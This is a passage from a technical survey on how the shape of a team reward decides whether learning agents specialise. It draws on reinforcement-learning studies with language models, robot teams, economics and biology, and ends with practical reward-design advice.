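GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that varied answers make sense when it is unclear which answer is wanted. In their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), the model writes n independent answers, which are scored under a collection of possible reward functions. ROSA takes the highest score any answer gets under each function and averages these scores. If we treat answers as agents and reward functions as tasks, this average is the (mean, max) reward.

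Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, each of which pays 1 for a different answer and 0 for anything else. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the expected score is

(1/m)·Σᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

With two or more answers per group, each term rises more slowly as pᵢ grows, so the best policy gives all m answers equal probability. If the reward uses the mean instead of the max, every policy that chooses only among these answers earns 1/m, so variety makes no difference.

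A max reward isn't enough by itself to favour specialised agents. With one known reward function, a model that always gives the best answer already earns the highest possible score. This corresponds to an effort table with only one task, so the agents have nothing to divide between them.

When some reward functions are more likely than others, the best mix also depends on the group size. For two reward functions with probabilities α₁ and α₂, the paper's general formula simplifies to

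p₁/p₂ = (α₁/α₂)^(1/(n − 1))

If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the model should give the less likely answer 20% of the time in groups of two, 33% in groups of three and 41% in groups of five. Very large groups make learning harder, because almost any mix of answers then covers everything. For example, with two equally likely reward functions and groups of 20 answers, a 70/30 mix earns 0.9996, almost as much as an even mix.

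GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that other rules can replace the max. When each answer is either right or wrong, a rule can do so if every further right answer raises the score, but by less than the one before. This is compatible with the convex inner rule of the curvature theory, because an answer that is right or wrong is like indivisible effort, so what matters is how much a second agent adds to a task that already has one. Soft-max with t = 1, which they also tested, meets the condition. The first right answer among eight earns 0.28, and a second adds 0.20.

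In one test, a small model wrote sequences of whole numbers. One reward function paid 1 if all the numbers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if they all had the opposite parity. The other function reversed the signs. The two rewards average to zero, so a model trained on the average had nothing to learn from, while ROSA produced both kinds of answer. In a mathematics test, four reward functions each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training did. The researchers had to build the kind of variety they wanted, in this case length, into the reward functions.

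Answers sampled independently from one policy can differ, but the policy can't assign each answer a fixed role. With eight equally likely reward functions and eight answers, the best such policy earns 0.656, the same as a shared policy earns by choosing at random in the one-step games. Eight answers with assigned roles would earn 1.

### Answers written one after another

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri et al., 2026) removes this limit by having the model write three answers in a row. The model can take its earlier answers into account, so it can deliberately make the second differ from the first. All three answers receive the same reward, as members of a team would.

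Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) is for rewards with several components, such as a separate test result for each requirement of a program. It draws many random weightings of the components, takes the best weighted score among the three answers for each weighting, and averages these scores. The objective is again (mean, max), with weightings as the tasks.

When two components have weights w and 1 − w, and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) together earn 0.75 on average, while two copies of either earn 0.5. Two copies of an answer that scores (0.8, 0.8) earn 0.8. The theory's fixed effort budget excludes this case because an agent can't give 0.8 to both tasks, but a single answer can score 0.8 on both components. Replacing one copy with the (1, 0) answer still raises the average reward, but only to 0.82.

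The benefit of variety depends on how much the reward components differ on which answer is best. On a dataset of ordinary chat requests, five quality scores agreed almost completely, and VPO did no better than training on a single score.

In the main tests, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and recorded the best score under one fixed weighting. The tasks were multi-step reading questions (MuSiQue), mazes, chains of logical clues (EUREQA) and software tool calls (ToolRL).

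| Training | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single-answer prompt) | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| One answer, fixed weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| One answer, random weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Best of several independent answers, fixed weights | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Three answers in a row, fixed weights | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
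| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

Without a max, random weights made almost no difference, as expected, because each answer then has to do well under the average weighting. VPO had the highest score of the trained models on three tasks and nearly tied for the highest on ToolRL. However, the untrained model did best on Maze, so training made good answers more common but reduced the best score among 30 answers. With only three answers per question, training on the best of several independent answers under fixed weights beat VPO on every task except EUREQA.

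That method also produced more varied answers than ordinary training, even though it uses one fixed reward. This is consistent with the result about a single known reward function, because a model that can't identify the right answer is in much the same position as one with several possible reward functions. In both cases, varied attempts raise the chance that at least one is good.

Variety alone doesn't explain the scores. On MuSiQue, the model that wrote three answers in a row under fixed weights produced answers that differed more in their reward components than VPO's did, but its best answers were much worse.

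### Roles in a polluted orchard

In the methods so far, the "agents" are answers to one question. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) instead trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to act together in grid-world games. The agents shared a frozen model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Every agent received the same team return.

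In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and the return is the number of apples the team eats. With separate adapters, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners and one hardly moved. The team ate 93 apples per episode on average, compared with 0.1 for a team with one shared adapter.

The reward roughly matches (min, mean), because the team needs both cleaning and eating, whoever does them. Under the theory, this pair produces a gain only when agents can't divide their effort. Agents in Cleanup can switch jobs, but they lose time travelling between the river and the orchard, so some advantage for specialists is plausible.

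The gap of 93 apples exaggerates that advantage, because the shared-adapter team sometimes reached about 55 apples during training but couldn't sustain it. When Mao and Perrault kept the separate adapters but let the agents write actions freely instead of choosing from a menu, all seven agents ate apples and no stable roles appeared, so separate adapters were not enough to create roles. This team still averaged 60 apples, although its results varied widely.

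Mao and Perrault report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, which adds up to more than the team's average of 93. The individual figures may come from an unusually good run or from more than one episode. Mao and Perrault checked the role assignment on only one training seed.

### The same reward in two kitchens

Mao and Perrault used the same method in Overcooked, where the return is the number of soups that two cooks deliver. In one kitchen, each cook could reach everything needed to make a soup. The team delivered 6.8 soups on average, but the cooks never handed anything to each other. One did most of the work, and the other chose to wait 72% of the time.

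When each cook can finish a soup alone, the return is the same whoever delivers it. This is close to the (mean, mean) case, which gives agents no reason to form roles, so the lack of hand-offs fits the curvature account. The waiting does not fit, because cooks who work more should make more soup. As in the tag game with eight chasers, the shared reward probably reinforced waiting whenever the partner succeeded.

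Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, which may be an overstatement. The cooks delivered 4 and 2 soups when tested alone, while the team delivered 6.8. Unless the test conditions differed, this suggests that the second cook contributed something.

In another kitchen, the ingredients were on one side and the pots and serving window on the other. The trained team delivered 7.6 soups, and neither cook could deliver any alone. The reward still counted soups, but each soup now needed work from both sides, so the layout in effect put a min over the two halves of the job, which a designer would miss by looking only at the reward formula. The cooks also could no longer swap places, so the theory doesn't cover this game.

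Agents sharing one adapter delivered only 2.3 soups in the kitchen where cooks could work alone, even though the reward there doesn't require them to take different roles. As in the robot experiments, the gap may come from how well each team learned.

### An organisation with one set of weights

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger team in which every agent runs the same 120-billion-parameter model. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists and gives each a written role. The agents share files and exchange messages. The training method adds up all the agents' rewards and uses the total to reinforce or discourage everything they wrote.

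Over 200 training steps, organisations changed how they divided their work. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Plans that gave each agent a different component to build fell from 71% to 36%, while plans with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

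By the stricter definition of Bettini and colleagues, these roles are only apparent, because every agent would respond the same way to the same text, although in practice the agents receive very different text. In Cleanup, a shared adapter failed to produce lasting roles even though the example prompts gave each agent's number and position. A detailed job description may separate agents better than a number, but the two studies also differ in model size, tasks and training, so comparing them can't show whether the prompts explain the different results.

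Avalon's reward sums over agents, but each agent's reward already depends on everyone's work, so this is not the theory's inner sum. The relevant aggregation happens inside each environment. If the score is the share of software tests that pass, the outer rule is a mean over tests, and the inner rule is close to a max because one working version of a feature is enough. These two rules would favour giving each agent its own component, but training moved away from such plans, probably because software components must fit together and a review has no value until there is something to review. The effort table treats tasks as separate, so it can't represent this dependence.

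Other parts of the training encouraged teamwork directly. Each run had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five. Without a limit, a single agent could do all the jobs in turn and earn the same reward, much as one chaser could catch both escapees in tag. Training also penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed.

Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in CEO and the model's earlier training on human text may have shaped the roles. They also didn't train an organisation under a different team reward for comparison. The study shows that roles can develop under a collective reward, but not that the shape of the reward caused them.

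### Agreement and correctness can favour the same team

A reward that mixes two goals may look like a test of uniform against varied behaviour without being one. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, trained four small language models to answer multiple-choice science questions in turn. Each could read the earlier answers. The team reward was

α·(share of agents who are right) + (1 − α)·(correct consensus)

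Correct consensus is the share of agents who give the most common answer if that answer is right, and zero otherwise. The two parts are therefore equal whenever the right answer is the most common one. They differ only when the majority, or the largest group, is wrong:

| Answers (A is right) | Share right | Correct consensus |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B, B, C | 0.25 | 0 |

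At every α, the team does best when all agents give the right answer. The share of agents who are right is an inner mean over a single useful task, so a specialist has no other task to take. Rewarding correct consensus adds a threshold, which makes scattered answers even less valuable.

Deshmukh and colleagues varied α to test COSAC, a method for estimating how much each agent contributed. COSAC learned faster than the other methods at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, though at α = 1 one of them reached a slightly higher final reward. The experiment covered ten questions and didn't measure role diversity, so it isn't evidence for or against the curvature theory.

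COSAC's basic version estimates credit by fitting a sum of separate values, one for each agent's action. Such a sum can't represent a reward that depends on whether two actions match. In an experiment with such a reward, adding terms for pairs of actions cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. The (min, max) reward, which favours specialists, has the same structure when there are two agents and two indivisible tasks, since it is 1 if the agents choose different tasks and 0 otherwise. If both agents start by choosing at random, the fitted sum gives every choice the same value, so neither agent has a reason to specialise.

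### A max needs someone to find the best answer

The ROSA and VPO tests assume that someone can identify the best answer in a group. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, examine what happens when the selection is imperfect. If a team's answers have average quality M and the best has expected quality O, they model the quality of the selected answer as

Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M

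Here s is the quality of the selector. The team gets the mean, M, at s = 0 and the max, O, at s = 1. Suppose a varied team has M = 0.6 and O = 0.8, while every answer from a uniform team has quality 0.7. The varied team does better only if s is above 0.5. In general, the threshold is (q − M)/(O − M), where q is the quality of the uniform team's answers.

To test this, Maryanskyy and colleagues compared a varied team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three copies of Claude Opus on 42 open-ended tasks. They didn't train the models. The table shows how often each team's final answer beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with ties counted as half:

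| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, judges pick the best answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Varied, agents vote for an answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Varied, one model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Uniform, judges pick the best answer | 0.512 | 0.500 |

The original judges had also picked the winning answers, which probably inflated the first figure. When independent judges scored the answers, the varied team's advantage was about a third as large. It still appeared only when judges picked a single answer. Blending the answers did worse than using a single model, so it loses the benefit of a max.

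Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that copies of one model give the selector nothing to choose between. This was true of their uniform team, since independent judges rated every comparison involving it a tie, but it isn't true in general. Zarov and colleagues ran eight independent copies of Avalon-M1 and had another copy pick one result:

| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation with up to eight hires | Eight independent attempts, one selected |
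|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding facts) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 49.4% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 50.4% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 25.2% |

Independent attempts did best at finding facts, where one success is enough and the selector can often recognise it. The organisation did best on research reports and professional tasks, where agents could divide the work and combine their results, whereas selecting one of eight complete attempts leaves out whatever the other seven did better.

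## Earlier findings from robot teams, economics and biology

In the late 1990s, the roboticist Tucker Balch asked whether identical robots would learn different roles by themselves, and whether a team reward made this more likely than individual rewards did.

### Soccer robots and foraging robots

In *Learning Roles*, Balch (1997) gave four simulated soccer robots the same three skills: go to the ball, get behind the ball, or drop back towards their own goal. Each robot learned which skill to use when it was behind the ball and which to use when it wasn't, so it had nine possible policies. The opponents, three forwards and a goalkeeper, followed fixed, hand-written rules.

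Under the team reward, every robot received 1 when its team scored and −1 when the opponents scored. Under the individual reward, only the robot closest to the ball received the 1 or −1. The experiment included ten runs of 100 games for each reward, and a game ended after ten goals.

Balch measured diversity by grouping robots with the same policy and calculating the entropy of the group sizes,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

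where pₖ is the share of robots in group k. For four robots, H runs from 0 when all are alike to 2 when all differ.

| | Team reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | won 6–4 | lost 4–6 |
| Roles learned | one forward, one or two goalkeepers, one or two midfielders | four forwards |
| Entropy | 1.5 | 0 |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.25 | 0.05 |

All the robots began with the same blank policy, so the team-reward robots must have learned their differences. Under the individual reward, a goalkeeper would often be closest to the ball when the opponents scored and almost never when its own team did. It would collect penalties and almost no rewards, so no robot defended.

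The hand-written opponents had a goalkeeper and three forwards with the same policy as the four learned forwards. Two identical teams should draw on average, so the 4–6 losses suggest that a fourth forward was worth less than a goalkeeper, although the averages include games from early in training. These results are not enough to calculate a heterogeneity gain, which would require the score of the best of the nine possible uniform teams.

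Foraging gave the opposite result. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, had one to eight simulated robots search a field for 40 red and blue objects and carry each to the bin of its colour. He compared a team reward for every delivery, an individual reward for a robot's own deliveries, and an individual reward that also counted intermediate steps, such as picking up an object. The team reward again produced the most diverse robots, but they delivered the fewest objects. Robots with either individual reward did as well as the best hand-written strategy, in which all robots followed the same rules. The rank correlation between diversity and performance was −0.96.

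This correlation doesn't show that diversity caused the poor performance. Unlike the soccer robots, the foragers began with different random policies, so every team started out very diverse and performed badly. Learning could then lower diversity and raise performance at the same time. A team reward also gives a robot credit for deliveries it didn't contribute to, which makes learning harder, so teams trained with this reward may have stayed diverse because they had learned less.

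Hand-written strategies avoid this problem. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch describes two earlier comparisons of such strategies, one by Goldberg and Matarić and one of his own. Uniform teams did best in both.

Balch tentatively suggested that diversity is more likely to help when a task needs several agents, as soccer does and foraging doesn't. The curvature theory gives a reason to doubt this, because a food item that only the whole team can lift also needs several agents but favours agents that act alike. A more specific explanation is that deliveries add up the same way whoever makes them, while a soccer team that only attacks will concede goals. Balch's tests on real robots fit this. With 20 objects on the field, one robot delivered 8.4 on average and two delivered 14.6. The second robot therefore added about three quarters as much as the first, and part of the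 shortfall may be because fewer objects were left to find.

Like System Neural Diversity, Balch's entropy is zero for foragers with the same policy, even when they head for different objects.

But a reward that adds up deliveries doesn't always favour uniform policies. Kaminka and Douchan also model foraging with a reward equal to the number of items collected, and report that swarms do better when their robots adapt into different roles. Because the robots share a space, one robot's behaviour can affect how much another collects, an effect the reward formula leaves out.

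*Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* makes the comparison closest to the heterogeneity gain. Pairs of agents had to cooperate without communicating, and policies that let them specialise generally did at least as well as policies that forced them to be alike.

### Prat's theorem about who should be on a team

In Prat's economic model (*How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?*, 1998; published in 2002 as *Should a team be homogeneous?*), a manager fills a fixed number of jobs with people of different backgrounds. A person's background determines what they notice, and so which mistakes they make. The manager gives each person a rule for acting on what they notice. As in the curvature theory, swapping two people's actions doesn't change the payoff.

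Whether a payoff favours specialised or uniform agents depends on whether it is supermodular or submodular. Suppose two people can each choose a low action, 0, or a high one, 1. The payoff is supermodular if the sum of the payoffs for the two matched pairs, (1, 1) and (0, 0), is at least the sum for the two mixed pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is submodular if the sum for the matched pairs is at most the sum for the mixed pairs.

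| Payoff | Matched pairs | Mixed pairs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller action | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | supermodular |
| Larger action | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | submodular |
| Sum of actions | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | both |

A payoff is supermodular if one person's extra effort is worth more when the other does more, and submodular if it is worth less.

One of Prat's examples is a firm whose two divisions each make one component of a product. The firm sells only complete products, so its sales depend on the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose the firm could sell 120 products, but each manager has an even chance of underestimating demand and making only 80 components instead of 120. If the managers share a background and always make the same quantity, the firm sells 100 products on average. If their errors are independent, at least one manager makes only 80 in three cases out of four,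 and average sales fall to 90. If sales depended on the larger quantity instead, they would average 100 with shared errors and 110 with independent ones.

Prat proves that when the payoff is supermodular, at least one of the best teams consists of people with the same background. When the payoff is submodular, at least one of the best teams has two or more backgrounds, provided that the payoff is also concave and at least two backgrounds tie for the best single-background team. Without a tie, one background might be better than the rest. The concavity condition excludes a plain max, but independent mistakes are still an advantage under a max, because Prat's separate result about mistakes doesn't need concavity.

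A second example shows how this differs from curvature over effort. Two researchers look for a discovery that is equally likely to be in either of two fields. Their chance of success is proportional to the square root of the total time they spend on the right field, and equals 1 if both work there full time. Suppose training leads each researcher to favour the right field 70% of the time. Two researchers with the same training do best by spending about 84% of their time on the field they both favour, which gives a 76% chance of success. If their errors are independent and each works full time on the field they favour, the chance is 79%.

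Under the curvature theory, this reward has a heterogeneity gain of zero because success depends only on the total time spent on each field. The second pair does better because two independent judgements contain more information than one, and each researcher acts on their own.

Conversely, the sum of squared efforts is strictly Schur-convex, so it rises when effort becomes more uneven. But one agent's effort doesn't change the value of another's, so the payoff is both supermodular and submodular, and Prat's distinction gives no reason to prefer variety.

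A short calculation connects the two tests. Suppose two interchangeable agents put equal effort into a task with a smooth score f. If one raises its effort by a small amount d and the other lowers its effort by d, the score changes by about

d²·(f₁₁ − f₁₂)

Here f₁₁ is the rate at which the return on an agent's own effort grows as that agent does more, and f₁₂ is the rate at which that return grows as the other agent does more. Prat's test uses only the sign of f₁₂, but whether uneven effort helps depends on the difference between f₁₁ and f₁₂.

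Prat's theorem also assumes that people can't tell each other what they have noticed before they act. If the two division managers could pool their estimates, different backgrounds would be at least as good as a shared one, wages aside, because the managers would know more and could still agree on the same quantity. A supermodular payoff therefore favours similar backgrounds only to the extent that communication is incomplete.

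Prat's examples are armies, which train officers in a few schools so that they will interpret events the same way, and university departments, which avoid hiring only their own graduates. These examples fit the theorem but don't test it, because he chose them to illustrate it. *Matching Information*, by Chade and Eeckhout, extends the idea to an economy that has to divide experts among many teams. When team payoffs are submodular in the members' characteristics, the best division gives each team a varied mix of experts.

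### Accelerating returns in biology

Biologists have mostly studied the other term, f₁₁. Returns accelerate if doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, give two typical causes. One is that a task takes a lot of effort before it yields anything. In volvocine algae, for example, a cell must grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce. The other is that tasks interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzymes that fix nitrogen.

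Cooper and colleagues model groups of genetically identical cells that divide their effort between helping the group survive and reproducing. A cell's fitness is its fertility multiplied by its chance of survival, and the group's fitness, which corresponds to the team reward, is the sum over its cells. They then ask whether a mutant strain in which some cells help slightly more and others slightly less would outcompete a group of identical generalists.

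They find three ways in which the mutants can win, matching the more general framework of Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012):

- Returns accelerate, so a cell that concentrates on one task becomes more productive.
- Some cells are better placed for one task than others, for example because they have more neighbours.
- Helpers and reproducers each make the other's specialisation more valuable.

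The first route corresponds to a positive f₁₁ and is closest to the convex inner rule of Amir and colleagues. The second lies outside their theory, which assumes that agents are interchangeable. The third requires a negative f₁₂, as in a submodular payoff, and can favour specialists even when returns diminish.

Two cells with linear returns are enough to show the third route. Suppose a cell that spends a share z of its effort on helping has a fertility of 1 − z and produces z units of a survival benefit. It keeps a fraction 1 − λ of this benefit and passes λ to its partner. Two identical cells do best when each splits its effort evenly between helping and reproducing, which gives a total fitness of 0.5. If one cell only helps and the other only reproduces, the helper has no offspring, while the reproducer has a fertility of 1 and receives a benefit of λ. Their total fitness is λ, so specialists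 do better when λ is above 0.5.

The formula above gives the same threshold. Here f is the group's fitness, with f₁₁ = −2(1 − λ) and f₁₂ = −2λ, so the difference is 4λ − 2, which is zero at λ = 0.5. At that value, the group's fitness is half the product of total fertility and total help. The curvature theory correctly predicts no gain for this combination of an outer product and an inner sum. At any other λ, fitness also depends on which cell receives the help, so the totals for the two tasks don't determine it.

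In larger groups, whether specialists do better depends on the group's structure. Cooper and colleagues find that with linear returns, cells in a filament must pass more than half of the benefit to their direct neighbours before specialists do better. In a well-mixed group of n cells, the threshold is (n − 1)/n, or 90% for ten cells.

Specialists also need a way to decide who does what. If the two cells in the example choose their roles at random, half the time they choose the same one and leave no offspring. Their average fitness is then λ/2, which is never more than the generalists' 0.5. Cooper and colleagues find that, in all three group structures they study, only accelerating returns can favour division of labour when cells specialise at random. They argue that this limits how often the other routes could have started division of labour, because a coordination mechanism would have had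 to evolve first or at the same time. Robots with a shared network and no way to sense one another face a similar problem.

### A principle of maximum heterogeneity

*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, April 2026) makes the much broader argument that any distributed production system that optimises its performance will become increasingly heterogeneous, up to a limit set by the demands on it. The paper applies this to ecosystems, economies, brains and computers, and uses it to recommend new designs for large AI computing systems.

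In their model, the possible operations lie on a circle. Each agent has a bell-shaped skill curve, whose centre marks its speciality and whose width shows how broad its skills are. The area under each curve is 1, much like the effort budget in the curvature theory. The team's output is a weighted sum of these curves, with weights that depend on how the agents are connected. The team does well if this output covers the demand.

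Because the contributions are added in an inner sum, the averaging argument from the curvature proofs applies, and giving every agent the team's weighted average curve would leave the output unchanged.

Heterogeneity helps in the model because agents usually can't have this average curve, since each agent is limited to one peak. If the demand has two narrow peaks on opposite sides of the circle, identical agents must either concentrate on one peak or spread much of their effort over operations nobody needs, while two groups of specialists can cover both. Heterogeneity helps under (min, mean) for the same reason when agents can't split their effort. The principle depends heavily on the single-peak assumption, which Artis and colleagues consider a good description of most kinds of agent, including general-purpose function approximators.

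Even with single peaks, some demands don't require different agents. If demand is the same all around the circle, identical agents with very broad skills can meet it almost perfectly. At a width of 3 radians, the skill curve is within about 2% of flat. Different agents would then have an advantage only if something else in the system penalised broad skills. If all the demand falls on a single operation, there are no separate operations to divide among the agents, although the paper argues against such perfectly uniform workloads.

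The model's basic production rule also leaves out tasks that fail when one agent is missing. This happens under (max, min), where making agents more different lowers the reward. The principle may describe many systems in which contributions add up and each agent has a limited range of skills, but it doesn't hold for every system that optimises its performance.

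## Choosing a team reward in practice

Suppose a designer has to choose a team reward for three robots that look after three stations in a factory. The designer can mostly make this choice by answering two questions about the job, and can then use simple arithmetic to work out, before any training, whether the robots should take separate stations.

### Two questions and a calculation

The inner rule depends on what the work at one station requires. If one robot is enough, as in reading a gauge, the rule is a max. If the robots' contributions add up, as in carrying boxes, it is a sum or a mean. If the job fails unless every robot takes part, as in lifting a heavy machine, it is a min.

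The outer rule depends on the value of finishing only some of the stations. It is a min if the result is useless until every station is done, a mean if each finished station has some value by itself, and a max if finishing any one station is enough.

The designer can then calculate what a few simple teams would earn:

| (U, T) | In words | One robot per station | All robots at one station | Every robot divides its effort equally |
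|---|---|---|---|---|
| (min, max) | Every station has a robot | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (mean, max) | As many stations as possible have a robot | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (max, max) | Some station has a robot | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (min, mean) | All stations get equal work, from anyone | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (mean, mean) | Any work counts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (max, mean) | The team's work all goes to one station | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
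| (min, min) | Every robot works at every station | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (mean, min) | All robots divide their effort alike | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (max, min) | All robots are at the same station | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The best uniform team earns the larger of the last two columns. If a robot can't divide its effort, the last column drops out.

Suppose the robots must read pressure gauges at three stations at the same moment. An incomplete set of readings is useless and one robot is enough to read each gauge, so the reward is (min, max). Each robot can be at only one gauge at a time, so specialists earn 1, while any uniform team earns 0 because all its robots are at the same gauge.

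Some jobs don't fit any of the rules exactly, but the same calculation still works. Suppose each station needs two robots, and each finished station has value. Three robots can finish only one station at a time, and a uniform team can do that too, so specialising adds no reward. With six robots, splitting into pairs increases the reward, as it did in level-based foraging.

### Softening a reward that rarely changes

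A hard min and a hard max make most of what the robots do irrelevant to the reward. Suppose that the robots can divide their effort and that, partway through training, they do so like this:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Robot 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Robot 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The largest efforts at the three stations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the (min, max) reward is the smallest of these, 0.4. A small change to any of the nine numbers except that 0.4 leaves the reward the same, so robot 1 gets no extra reward for covering station 1 slightly better. If robot 3 improves at station 3, the reward rises, but the algorithm also reinforces whatever the other two robots were doing at the time.

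The simplest remedy is to train with an outer mean, which gives a reward of 0.5 and counts the largest effort at every station. The best plan is still one robot per station, but a team that covers only two now earns 2/3 and may stop there if the third is hard to reach. The designer should therefore still judge the trained team by whether it covers all three.

A soft-max inner rule gives every robot at a station some weight. With an outer mean, a uniform team earns 0.33 at every temperature, while one robot per station earns 0.58 at t = 1, 0.79 at t = 2 and 0.99 at t = 5. For efforts that run from 0 to 1, values of t between 1 and 2 are a reasonable start. Higher values make soft-max more prone to the flaws described earlier, such as extra effort lowering the score. If the largest possible effort is 0.5, as in the navigation formula for three goals, the equivalent range is 2 to 4.

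Soft-max helps most once the robots have begun to differ. Suppose all three robots divide their effort equally among the three stations, and each then shifts 0.05 towards a different station, taking it evenly from the other two. The (mean, max) reward rises by 0.05. With a soft-max at t = 2 in place of the max, the reward rises by only about 0.0025, which random variation could easily obscure during learning.

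A sharp soft-max is a poor substitute for the outer min because, as shown earlier, it can give a lower reward for finishing a single task than for half-finishing it. With three stations, this problem starts at a τ of about −1.2, and mellowmax avoids it.

Researchers who plan the movements of single robots face similar choices, because they often score a plan with nested mins and maxes. In *STLCG++*, Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) describe a common practice in deep learning of starting training with a smooth version and sharpening it towards the end. A team reward could likewise start as a moderate soft-max and finish as the hard min or max.

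Smooth rules can also give too little weight to the worst value when they combine many values. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) scored a simulated robot arm by its worst moment, using a smooth min based on log-sum-exp. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on moments when the arm broke a rule fell from 0.22 to 0.04. A smooth min over a long list of tasks could similarly give too little weight to a neglected task.

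Their replacement ignores every value beyond a threshold distance from the extreme one, and its share stayed at 1. For N efforts, the version that replaces a max is

the largest possible value of Σ pᵢxᵢ − (γ/2)·Σ pᵢ², plus γ/(2N)

where the weights pᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, and γ sets the amount of smoothing. This rule is symmetric and convex, so it is Schur-convex at every setting, and it never falls when an effort rises. With γ = 0.5 and an outer mean, one robot per station earns 0.83 and a uniform team 0.33. Damera and colleagues tested the rule only on single robots, so how well teams learn from it is an open question.

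### Which network to train

If the robots should all do the same thing, as under (max, min), a shared network is the natural choice, since separate networks were slow to converge on the same action in the one-step games. If the robots should take different roles and can see one another, a shared network may still let them divide the stations, as it did in the range-sensor test. If they can't see one another, they need either separate networks or a shared network with an identity number as an extra input.

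Giving a shared network each agent's identity number doesn't always help, and how often the team receives a reward seems to matter. In experiments by Tessera and colleagues, shared networks struggled in Dispersion, where only reaching food earns a reward. They did about as well as separate networks in a navigation task where two or four agents had different goals, probably because the reward there changes at every step. With eight agents in the navigation task, hypernetworks did best.

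A hypernetwork is useful if the designer can't tell in advance whether the agents need roles. In a navigation task with four agents, Tessera and colleagues gave each agent an identity vector that changed during training. The vectors started at a cosine distance of 1 from each other. The average distance fell to 0.88 when all agents had the same goal and stayed at about 1 when their goals differed.

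For the three gauges, separate networks are a safe choice because three small networks take little compute to train and the robots never have to choose the same station.

### At every step, or by the end

So far, the robots have had to cover all three gauges at the same time. If the engineers only need each gauge read once per shift, the robots can take turns or even travel as a group.

Amir and colleagues allow the effort table to describe either a single step or a whole episode. These give different rewards. If rᵢⱼ(t) is 1 when robot i is at station j at step t and 0 otherwise, the reward for simultaneous coverage is

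Σₜ minⱼ maxᵢ rᵢⱼ(t)

and the reward for having visited every station by the end is

minⱼ maxₜ maxᵢ rᵢⱼ(t)

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on a robot's path, helps to distinguish such cases. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, "eventually" becomes a max over time, "always" becomes a min over time, and "and" becomes a min over requirements. The order of these operations changes what the team must do. A group that travels together can satisfy "each station eventually has a robot", which puts the max over time inside the min over stations, by visiting one station after another. The group can never satisfy "eventually, all stations have a robot at once", which puts the max over time outside the min over stations.

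Suppose every trip from the starting point to a station, or between two stations, takes 10 steps. Specialists reach all three stations at step 10, while a group reaches them at steps 10, 20 and 30.

| Reward | Episode length | One robot per station | Team travelling together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in which every station has a robot | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 for each step after the team has visited every station | 60 | 50 | 30 |
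| 1 at the end if the team has visited every station | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at the end if the team has visited every station | 25 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, roles bring no extra reward. The group finishes later, but still in time. One robot could do everything the group does alone, so a designer might ask whether the job needs three robots.

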